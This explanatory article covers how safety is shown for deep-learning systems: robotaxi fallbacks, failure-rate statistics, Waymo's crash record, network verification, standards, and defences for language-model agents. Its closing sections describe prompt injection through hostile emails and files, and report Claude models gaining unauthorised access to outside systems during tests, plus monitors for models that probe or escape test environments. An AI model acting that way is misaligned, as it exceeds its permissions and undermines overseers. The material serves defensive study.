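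Stranded robotaxis had repeatedly blocked streets in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have influenced Cruise's decision to make its cars pull over. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) records that Cruise later recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that the car would have remained stationary with the update.

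### Handing over to a person

A car can also hand control to someone inside it. In the research that Exponent cites, attentive drivers take an average of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to an expected hazard, and 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 60 to 90 metres in 2 to 3 seconds. A safe handover needs more time than this, because these figures are for people who are already driving, and someone who has been reading must first look up and work out what is happening.

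*Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that people who rely on a highly automated car may not be attentive or ready to take control. Even the backup driver in Uber's test car in Tempe, whose job was to watch the road, was distracted. A driver can reasonably take over at the end of a motorway section if the car gives plenty of warning, but is a poor fallback when the network misses a pedestrian.

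Remote operators have more time if the car has already stopped, but Kröger and Brettin consider the operators' task very difficult too. An operator has to understand the scene from the car's own data, establish that the cause of the stop is gone, and decide whether the car should stay put, rejoin traffic or limp elsewhere. The operator may be responsible for several cars, and may have to act suddenly after a long period with little to do. Kröger and Brettin expect errors to be likely at first and rarer with experience. Their list of nearly 30 reasons for a stop includes a lost radio connection, which also cuts off the operator.

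During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars asked for help at the same time. The cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit intersections that Saturday. The requests created a backlog, and slow responses added to the congestion. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

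Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's fleet in the city at about 1,000 cars. An example with invented request rates shows how an operator centre sized for unrelated problems can fail when the problems have a common cause. If each car normally sent one request an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, ten operators could handle 1,200 requests an hour, which would be more than enough. If a power cut made every car send ten requests an hour, they could answer only 12% of them. The stopped cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operators treat each car separately.

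Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross unlit intersections more decisively. That should reduce the number of requests, but it also makes safety depend more on the car's own decisions and less on the human fallback.

### Refusing to answer

Software that only produces text can fall back to refusing to answer, but how safe that is depends on the user's situation. Refusing to answer a history question usually does little harm. But a parent whose child has just swallowed two medicines may need to know at once whether the combination is dangerous. If the parent has no other source of advice, a refusal can do as much harm as a wrong answer.

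Let p be the probability that the answer is wrong, H the harm that a wrong answer does compared with no answer, and R the harm of withholding a right one. Refusing causes less harm on average if pH is greater than (1 − p)R, which means

p > R / (R + H).

For the history question, R is close to zero, so the system can refuse at the slightest doubt. If R is a quarter of H, it should refuse only when the answer has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. This rule requires a calibrated estimate of p, and the estimate is least reliable on unfamiliar questions.

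A designer can make refusals less harmful by adding a fixed message, such as the number of a poison control centre. The message is a simple backup that does less than the network but can be checked by a person in advance, though it only helps if somebody answers the phone. Other text systems cause a failure elsewhere when they stop producing output. If a model translating between a doctor and a patient stops during an emergency, the two can't communicate, so the hospital needs an interpreter on standby.

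### Actions that cannot be undone

Stopping can also come too late. Suppose a program moves money by withdrawing it from one account and then paying it into another. If a monitor halts the program between the two steps, the money is missing from both accounts. Databases prevent this by treating the steps as a single transaction, which either completes or leaves both accounts unchanged.

A recovery block falls back by restoring a saved state, but it can restore only what the system controls. It can recover a deleted file from a copy, for example, but not undo the disclosure of a confidential email. Bloomfield and Rushby call recovery after an unsafe failure "resilience". They consider it important for new technologies where some failures are acceptable, but not directly applicable where the harm would be irreversible. In those cases, they suggest applying its methods to early warnings and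 near misses, so that people can intervene before the harm occurs.

Designers can sometimes create time to intervene by delaying an action. A bank can hold a payment for an hour before sending it, and a mail server can hold a message for a minute. During that time, cancelling is a safe fallback, provided that the delay itself does no harm. Once the message has gone out, the system cannot return to an earlier state, so any check that could stop the message has to finish before it is sent.

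## Showing that the component fails rarely enough

No monitor catches every error and no fallback is always safe, so how often a system does harm also depends on how often its network makes a dangerous mistake. Engineers usually have a failure rate for a hydraulic valve or a flight-control program that they can defend to an assessor, but they don't have one for most deep learning components.

### How failure rates add up

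A safety case starts from a tolerable rate of harm and divides it among the parts of the system. Each part's share determines its assurance level. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a modest level of assurance, between weak and strong, that supports a failure rate of about one in a million. For systems that could threaten human survival, they suggest a rate of one in a trillion.

Suppose an automated car may fail dangerously at most once in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Engineers expect the sensors to contribute 1 × 10⁻⁸, the brakes 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the computer hardware 1 × 10⁻⁸, which leaves 6 × 10⁻⁸ for the perception network. If the only evidence about the network is 10,000 hours without a dangerous mistake, its true rate could still be 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is 3,000 times the limit for the whole car, and at that rate, making the brakes more reliable would barely reduce the total failure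 rate.

A safety design pattern can relax the requirement on the network. If a monitor misses one in 1,000 of the network's dangerous mistakes, the network can make 1,000 times more of them than it could without the monitor, or about one every 17,000 hours. The developers could demonstrate that rate with 50,000 failure-free hours instead of 50 million. But they still need a credible estimate of how often the network makes dangerous mistakes, and the monitor has to miss no more than one in 1,000 of the mistakes that this particular network makes.

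### How much testing a low rate takes

A component that fails with probability p on each trial will pass n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, engineers look for the p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After n failure-free trials, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The same rule works for hours of operation.

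| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time needed with 1,000 copies running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342 years |

Bloomfield and Rushby use a different rule. If a system has run for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, it has about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing. A target of 10⁻⁹ therefore takes about a billion hours of testing, or around 115,000 years for a single copy. This total is smaller than the one in the table because a 50% chance is a weaker requirement than 95% confidence.

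The target of 10⁻⁹ per hour comes from aviation, where regulators do not expect a catastrophic failure during the combined operational life of all aircraft of a type. Modern types make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby start from the US rate of slightly more than ten fatal accidents per billion miles. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that driverless cars ten times safer than people would be nowhere near good enough, since even 320 deaths a year in Germany would be a disaster. Cars 100 times safer than people would have about 3 fatal accidents per billion hours at 30 miles an hour, which is close to the aviation target. This reasoning depends on a guess about public opinion. A regulator could reasonably accept a weaker target, since a car ten times safer than people would prevent nine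 deaths in ten.

The arithmetic also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testers have to sample situations as often as they occur in operation and judge every result correctly, so driving around "randomly" is not enough. Abrecht and colleagues consider such a sample very difficult to obtain for camera data, particularly for rare events. Suppose a network makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours of heavy rain, and 1% of driving takes place in such rain. Its overall rate of dangerous mistakes is at least 10⁻⁵ per hour, but a test fleet that never drives in heavy rain could run for a million hours without encountering the problem.

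If one failure occurs during testing, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, provided that nobody changes the component. But developers normally want to correct the fault, and then they are testing a new component. With conventional software, they can often show that a correction affects only a few functions. Retraining a network can change every weight, so strictly the test count has to restart from zero.

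Reaching such rates by adding training data would also take a great deal of data. The National Academies recommend plotting a component's accuracy against the amount of training data, because these curves often follow a regular law that developers can use to estimate how much data they need. For example, if the error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a million takes a million times as much data.

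### What confidence in the design adds

Aircraft software meets its targets without billions of hours of testing because engineers also examine how it was designed and built. Conservative Bayesian inference combines the confidence they gain from this with test results. Suppose they are 95% confident that a program has no dangerous faults. For the 5% chance that it does, the method conservatively assumes that the faults cause failures at whatever rate makes the forecast worst.

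Let c be the confidence that there are no faults, and let x be the probability that a faulty program would have passed n hours of tests. After those n hours, the probability of another m hours without failure is at least the lowest value, for any x between 0 and 1, of

(c + (1 − c)x^(1 + m/n)) / (c + (1 − c)x).

With c = 0.95, the program has at least a 98.7% chance of running another n hours without failure and a 96.4% chance of running another 10n hours. If we have no prior confidence and treat all failure rates as equally likely, the chances after the same tests are only 50% and 9%.

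Bloomfield and Rushby use this tenfold extension to introduce a system gradually. If the first few copies will run for 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to put them into service. The first year's operation then justifies a larger fleet in the second, and so on. A fleet that grew tenfold each year would pass a billion hours of operation in its fifth year.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman criticises this approach when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when the developers already had good reasons for confidence. Koopman also objects that early users face a higher risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that they do, but consider this acceptable if the risk is tolerable from the start and the developers use later experience to reduce it. They also require that the future resemble the past, and software updates or changes in the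 software's surroundings can break that resemblance.

Engineers cannot get prior confidence that an opaque network has no dangerous faults by inspecting it, because they cannot read millions of learned weights as they would a program's code. If they were only 10% confident of this before the component ran for n hours without failure, the guaranteed minimum chance of another 10n failure-free hours would fall from 96% to 16%.

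For many networks, even a 10% probability of having no faults would be too high an estimate. The detectors in Nagao and Machida's experiment, for example, made mistakes on ordinary simulated streets. Developers would have to argue that such mistakes are almost never dangerous, which requires knowing what the network will do in situations they have not tested. Delseny and colleagues, whose group included engineers from aviation, railways and the car industry, listed probabilistic assessment and verifiability among the seven main challenges for certifying machine learning.

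### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the strongest published operating record of any road vehicle that depends on deep learning. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its published rates and differences give approximately these totals:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
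|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The difference in injury crashes is far too large to be chance. Waymo adjusts the human rate for unreported crashes, using a US government estimate that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

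An independent study found a similar pattern over roughly 50 million miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Washington's *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety considers Waymo's data promising but narrow. NAMIC, a trade association for insurers, still wants claims data on causes and repair costs before its members rate automated miles differently.

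The improvement varies by place and type of crash. Injury crashes were 90% less frequent in San Francisco but only 65% less frequent in Los Angeles. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive within a city, but lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. The human figures also exclude freeways, from which California barred Waymo's driverless cars in November, so they are not a suitable comparison for those roads.

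A low death rate is much harder to demonstrate. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and does not publish a separate rate for them. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, about three people would die over the distance Waymo has driven. Even if none had died, the 3/n rule would show with 95% confidence only that Waymo's death rate was below the national average. Showing that it was a tenth of that average would take about 2.7 billion miles without a death.

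The national average is also a rough benchmark. It includes freeways and rural roads, and it counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles involved in crashes. Waymo advises against national benchmarks because crash rates vary widely by location. The average is changing too. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026.

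The record therefore supports a strong claim about injuries and a fairly strong one about serious injuries and deaths combined. If the true count in that combined category is three and the human benchmark is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. That makes a lower death rate plausible, because many crashes that could seriously injure someone could also kill. But the ratio of deaths to injuries in human driving may not apply to automated cars, which can make mistakes that people rarely make, as the Cruise car did when it moved off with a pedestrian underneath it.

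The crash record also does not give a failure rate for any individual network, because it covers a whole system with several kinds of sensor, maps, fallbacks and remote staff. Another manufacturer therefore could not take one of Waymo's detectors and use the 82% in its own safety case. Waymo also approves each software release separately, so the 271 million miles do not describe a single fixed system. Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before releasing it, using a separate safety case, and uses the crash comparison only as a later check.

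### Proving what a network will do

Bloomfield and Rushby would guard the network instead of assuring it. Other researchers hope to assure the network itself, most ambitiously through formal verification. A proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs nobody would think to test.

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum and replace it with zero if it is negative. Each unit is therefore either on (it outputs the sum) or off (it outputs zero). For any given on-off pattern, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, so a verifier has to rule out most of them without examining them one by one.

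A verifier can often rule out patterns of on and off units by calculating bounds. Suppose a unit computes 2x − y, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. The result is between 0.5 and 1.1, so the unit is on for every input in the region, and the verifier can ignore all patterns in which the unit is off. If the bounds included zero, the verifier would have to tighten them or consider both cases.

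An early test case for verification was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of experimental networks for the system. One such property might be that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a later comparison of verification tools for this task, in which no tool was both complete and scalable. A complete tool always reaches an answer eventually, while faster ones may report that they cannot decide.

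Verifiers have since improved considerably, partly through an annual competition, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Its benchmarks have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But parameter count alone is a misleading measure of progress. For an image classifier, a verifier typically checks whether the answer stays the same when every pixel value of one image changes by at most a small amount.

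If a robustness proof allows each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 image to stay the same or move one level up or down, it covers about 10^71,800 versions of the image. But the next frame from a car's camera will usually differ by more than that, so the proof does not apply to it. The proof also does not show that the original answer was right, since a network that consistently labels a scooter rider as a pedestrian can be provably robust.

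The National Academies wrote in 2025 that methods for certifying robustness cover very restricted kinds of attack and do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing. VGG-16 is an exception to the claim about scale if "large" refers only to the number of parameters. Proofs about individual images also have the same statistical limit as testing. If developers sample n images from real use and prove that the network is correct and robust around each one, they can still only put an upper bound of about 3/n on the share of other images where this does not hold.

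Scores from simulated attacks fall much further short of what a safety case needs. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them within a set limit. The National Academies found that researchers had not raised it much above 70% on RobustBench, a long-established public benchmark. Where attackers can alter what the camera sees, even the best of those classifiers would be wrong on more than a quarter of the images. This does not mean that a car's detector will be wrong that often in ordinary driving.

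### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that an algorithm that solved it in time polynomial in the network's size would also provide a polynomial-time algorithm for every other problem in NP. Nobody knows whether such algorithms exist, because whether P equals NP is an open question. Researchers often say that exact verification takes exponential time, but this is unproven.

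NP-completeness does not by itself imply exponential time. Many claims that a problem takes exponential time also relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Because researchers can translate 3-SAT problems into questions about ReLU networks, a verifier that was always much faster than exponential would have solved 3-SAT that fast too. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

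Nobody can now cite that hypothesis to show that exact verification must take exponential time. Christensen and colleagues write that Reluplex's running time grows exponentially with network size. That is still a fair description of Reluplex in bad cases, but nobody has shown that it applies to every possible tool.

The practical effect is small so far. A running time such as 2^(n/log₂ n) is less than exponential but can still be impractical. With n = 1,000, it is already about 10³⁰ steps. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT also does not automatically produce a fast verifier. Translating a network into 3-SAT means writing out its arithmetic bit by bit, which could turn 300 units into a million variables. At that size, the same formula gives about 2^50,000 steps, far more than the 2³⁰⁰ patterns the verifier started with. Someone may find a better algorithm designed for networks, but it would still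 need a precise property to prove, and there is none for "contains a pedestrian".

### Learning assurance and other standards

Regulators and standards bodies have mostly chosen instead to control how developers build and check a network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this learning assurance. Conventional aviation projects follow a V-shaped process, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA's W-shaped process adds steps for managing data, training the model and verifying it. Developers then verify the model again in the form that will run on the aircraft, because converting it to that form can introduce errors.

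In one of its objectives, EASA asks for quantified limits on how much worse a network may perform on new data than on its training data. Statistical learning theory provides such limits, but they grow with the complexity of the model. In a simplified version, the extra error is at most √(d/n), where d measures the model's complexity and n is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the limit is 1% for a simple model with d = 100. For a network with d = 25 million, it is 500%, which is useless because any network satisfies it. EASA acknowledges that these limits are usually too loose for large networks.

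EASA's guidance is still developing. Issue 02 of its concept paper (2024) covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. A proposed Issue 03 extends the scope to AI in general and was still open for consultation when Christensen and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper. They also say that AS6983, a joint standard from the aviation bodies SAE and EUROCAE, is forthcoming.

Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that conventional aviation processes can accommodate machine learning up to level C in selected applications, such as recognising runway signs. This weakens Fenn and colleagues' objection that there is no accepted way to assure a network to level C, although these demonstrations do not amount to general acceptance. Christensen and colleagues consider the standard verification methods insufficient at the stricter levels.

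AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method the University of York published in 2021, helps developers construct the safety argument. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. If a car must stop for pedestrians, for example, developers have to derive how far away the network must detect them and explain why the training data are adequate for that distance. AMLAS is guidance, not a standard that a regulator enforces.

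For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence, which ISO published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard. It supplements older standards such as ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed. Abrecht and colleagues note that ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to keep monitoring vehicles on the road.

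These documents make it harder for a developer to overlook missing data or a badly chosen requirement. But following the process is not yet a sound basis for concluding that the network fails less than once in a million hours. For conventional aircraft software, decades of safe operation support such a conclusion. Learning assurance has no comparable history, and a perception network that passes every stage may still make mistakes regularly. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that current machine learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods give too little weight to rare events. They call for components with verified accuracy throughout their operating domain.

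### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets the more ambitious goal of giving AI systems quantified safety guarantees. This would require a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it does not.

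For a drone in a restricted airspace, the world model could contain the drone's equations of motion and the strongest expected wind, and the specification would be the boundary of the airspace. A proof would then cover every command the network might give. For a household robot, the model would also have to describe how children behave and what happens when someone knocks over a pan of hot oil.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider such proposals "speculative" and do not think that preventing faults can be the main safety strategy for AI. Andrew Dickson objects more specifically in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a mathematical model and can be no better than the model's fit to the physical world. Supporters can reply that every engineering calculation relies on a model, and that an explicit model is easier to criticise than millions of weights.

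That reply works well for the drone. For the robot, an engineer would still have to estimate how often the world model is wrong, and that failure rate is also hard to establish. Finding long proofs looks much less like the main obstacle now that AI has produced a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but writing an accurate model of a kitchen remains difficult.

### Safety Nets

For a few tasks, developers can check a network on every input it will ever receive, so they need neither statistics nor a model of the wider world. Christensen and colleagues use this approach for aircraft collision avoidance. Conventional software for the new ACAS X family of systems chooses its advice from a table calculated in advance. The original table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. A much smaller version still needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, but the flight management computer they cite has 512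 megabytes. Developers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less space, but the networks sometimes gave the wrong advice.

A Safety Net corrects all of these mistakes. After training, developers run the network on each input in the table and compare its advice with the correct entry. Where the two differ, they store the input and the correct advice in a second, smaller lookup table. During a flight, the system uses the stored advice if the current input is in the second table, and the network's advice otherwise. A bad network makes the second table larger, but the system's advice is still correct.

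This reverses some normal rules of machine learning. Developers usually keep test data separate from training data, because a network that has memorised its examples may do badly on new ones. Christensen and colleagues train and test on the whole table, so there are no new examples and memorising the table is the goal. The difference between performance on training data and on new data, which EASA wants developers to limit, is therefore zero.

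They built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source systems. HCAS advises pilots to turn left or right, and VCAS advises them to climb or descend.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked for each network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Inputs the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

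The Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS both fit into the flight computer's memory and answer in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation. Christensen and colleagues report a size reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS, but their baseline is a much larger system that takes 4 gigabytes, while HCAS and VCAS are simplified. HCAS has about 2.2 million inputs, so a plain list with one byte of advice for each would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of its Safety Net. For VCAS, a plain list would take about 35 MiB instead of 223. The researchers estimate that better encoding would shrink the VCAS version to about 20 MiB, and they present their results as a demonstration of the method, not as a size estimate for a certified product. It remains to be tested whether the method saves space at full scale, where each network would have to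 cover up to 1.2 billion inputs.

The guarantee covers only the points on a grid, but a real aircraft can be anywhere between them. The system rounds each measurement to the nearest point, and the proof does not show that the advice for that point is right for the aircraft's actual position. An earlier version, from 2021, verified whole regions between the points, but only for one time to closest approach and one fixed speed for each aircraft. Both versions also assume that the original table is correct, so the Safety Net reproduces any bad advice in it exactly.

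Within these limits, the method avoids having to estimate a failure rate, because the network has no uncorrected mistakes on the grid. The method needs a complete list of inputs and a correct answer for each, and neither exists for a camera-based detector. Even if someone could supply the answers, a network that was wrong on one in a million of the 10^362,500 possible images would need a lookup table with 10^362,494 entries.

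## Patterns proposed for language models and agents

Developers can't build a Safety Net for a general-purpose language model, because its input and output can be any text. If the model runs as an agent, meaning it can use tools such as a browser or an email account, it can also take any action those tools allow. Developers also can't derive a tolerable failure rate from the harm a mistake would do, because they may not know what people will use the model for, which could be anything from wording a birthday card to comparing two drug doses.

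### How much of the system is AI

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) arranges systems on a scale from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". Self-driving cars are near the first end, with a lot of conventional engineering surrounding the learned components. Their developers treat those components as untrusted black boxes and place safeguards around them. Next are systems built for one purpose that AI makes possible, such as logistics. Engineers can use that purpose to identify the harms to expect, and from those work out how much assurance the system needs. Further along, a ready-made language model performs most of the system's functions, and the rest is little more than a wrapper. The far end is a generic model with a prompt and perhaps some tools, which people use for programming, correspondence and almost anything else done at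 a computer.

The conditions for the classic patterns get harder to meet along this scale. Bloomfield and Rushby write that correctness is hard to specify and check for a general-purpose agent. A correct output can also be harmful. If someone asks for help breaking into a computer network, a vote among three accurate models will produce accurate help. Safety patterns would miss this harm because they catch departures from required behaviour, and the models did what the user required.

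Bloomfield and Rushby don't think training can make such systems dependable. They describe everything a language model writes as a hallucination, and further training as a way of suppressing the harmful and useless ones. They expect this to remain imperfect because there are huge numbers of defects, each of them rare. The system therefore needs external checks, which they concede will probably involve more AI. They want AI checkers to be different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. Reliability is hard to demonstrate at the far end of the scale, where there may be no agreed right answer to measure it against.

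Developers and researchers have proposed several patterns for language models and agents. Each helps restore one or more of the conditions that held for the A310.

| Pattern | How it works | What it helps restore | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Software or a model scans text on its way in or out | Failures visible at run time, in part | False alarms |
| Model judge | A second model reviews an answer or a planned action | A check on outputs that no written rule covers, in part | Delay and expense |
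| Fixed list or format | The model chooses among actions or values that engineers have defined | Outputs that software can check | The system can't do anything else |
| Separate reading from acting | The model that reads untrusted text has no tools | A simple, assured checker | Some tasks become impossible |
| Permissions and sandbox | Conventional software limits what the agent can reach | A simple, assured checker | The agent may lack something it needs |
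| Human approval | A person confirms an action before it happens | A safe state before an irreversible step | Time and attention |

### Filters and model judges

Many of these patterns are meant to stop prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so instructions hidden in a web page or an email can redirect it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a now-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without any action by the user.

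An input filter checks for such text before it reaches the model. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of patterns for agents, includes an input filter called Prompt Guard. It compares the input with known templates and checks for attempts to override the agent's instructions or to disguise text with an unusual encoding. If it finds something, it logs the attempt, rejects or cleans the text, and alerts the operator. The catalogue lists false alarms as the drawback. An output filter checks the model's reply and can block, for example, account numbers or links that could carry private data to an outside server.

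A filter's detection rate can be misleading because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 99% of hostile messages, and an attacker sends 100 that differ enough for the filter's errors to be independent. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A judge is a second model that reviews the first one's answer or planned action. It can apply rules that a keyword search can't express, such as "don't discourage the patient from seeing a doctor". But it may share the first model's errors, as panels of judges do, and if it reads the same hostile text, that text may mislead it too. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) accept that detection systems make attacks harder, because an attacker has to deceive both the agent and the detector, but they consider such defences heuristic and unable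 to guarantee that no attack succeeds.

After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic used Claude as a judge in 2026 to look for more such cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search in two stages. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

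Finding all four incidents is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. The four also occurred in tests built by the same partner, so they may be more similar to one another than to undiscovered incidents. A judge also can't detect incidents in transcripts it never receives. An earlier, AI-driven search had missed a whole set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including those of the fourth incident.

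Reviewing transcripts afterwards doesn't prevent harm, so Anthropic also built a classifier that monitors tests as they run. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This monitor has a good safe state because stopping a test by mistake wastes only some time. The designers can therefore make it much more sensitive than a monitor that stops a car in traffic.

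### Restricting what the model can output

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what kinds of restricted agent could be both useful and resistant to prompt injection. Their main principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees.

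The most restrictive pattern is the action selector. A customer-service agent might have three actions: retrieve a link to the customer's last order, refer the customer to the password settings, or refer the customer to the payment settings. The model picks one based on the request and never receives the result. An engineer can examine all three actions in advance, like the inputs of the A310's AND function. A hostile message can at worst trigger the wrong one of three harmless actions. But the agent can't help with requests that those actions don't cover, such as a complaint about a damaged parcel.

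Restricting the format of an output can protect whatever receives it. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads every file, an attacker could put instructions in one of them to send other documents to a stranger. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model with no tools reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Conventional software can reject any answer other than yes or no, so the answer can't carry instructions from the file. An attacker can still get a file wrongly classified as an invoice, but a fake invoice would achieve the same.

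A third restriction, the context-minimisation pattern, limits what stays in the model's context. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text intended to make it offer a huge discount. The agent turns the request into a database query, and the system deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply. The model's input then includes the current offers but not the text about the discount. This works only if the reply doesn't depend on anything else in the message.

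### Separating reading from acting

Many tasks require an agent to read free text and use it. One pattern is to have the agent choose its actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, the assistant can plan to read the calendar and then send an email to the manager's address. Text in a calendar entry can't add another step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

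The dual LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose the user wants to reply to a letter by email. The privileged model prompts the quarantined model to find the writer's email address. Conventional software, called the orchestrator, stores the address in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model then calls the email tool with that name, and the orchestrator fills in the address when the email is sent.

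The address may still be wrong, because the letter can mislead the quarantined model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that adds a defence against this. Its privileged model writes a short program for the whole task, and a conventional interpreter runs it. The interpreter labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against written policies. One policy might forbid sending a private file to an address that came from an untrusted letter.

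Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks such as handling email and bank payments. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with provable security, whereas an undefended system solved 84%. That is a modest drop in exchange for a proof, but the proof covers only violations of the written policies, and people must write suitable policies for each tool.

The benchmark average also does not show that this pattern excludes some tasks altogether. If a user says "do whatever this email asks", nobody can write the program without first reading the email. In ten case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the most widely applicable of their six patterns, the dual LLM, suited only five. It was the only one of the six that applied to a software engineering agent.

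### Permissions, sandboxes and human approval

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend some safeguards for agents of any design. One is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can run programs without affecting anything outside. Another is to limit the agent's permissions to the actions its task requires. For example, an agent that summarises email needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. Neither safeguard requires understanding the model, because the operating system blocks a forbidden action whether it is a mistake, a response to a hostile instruction or a reasonable step.

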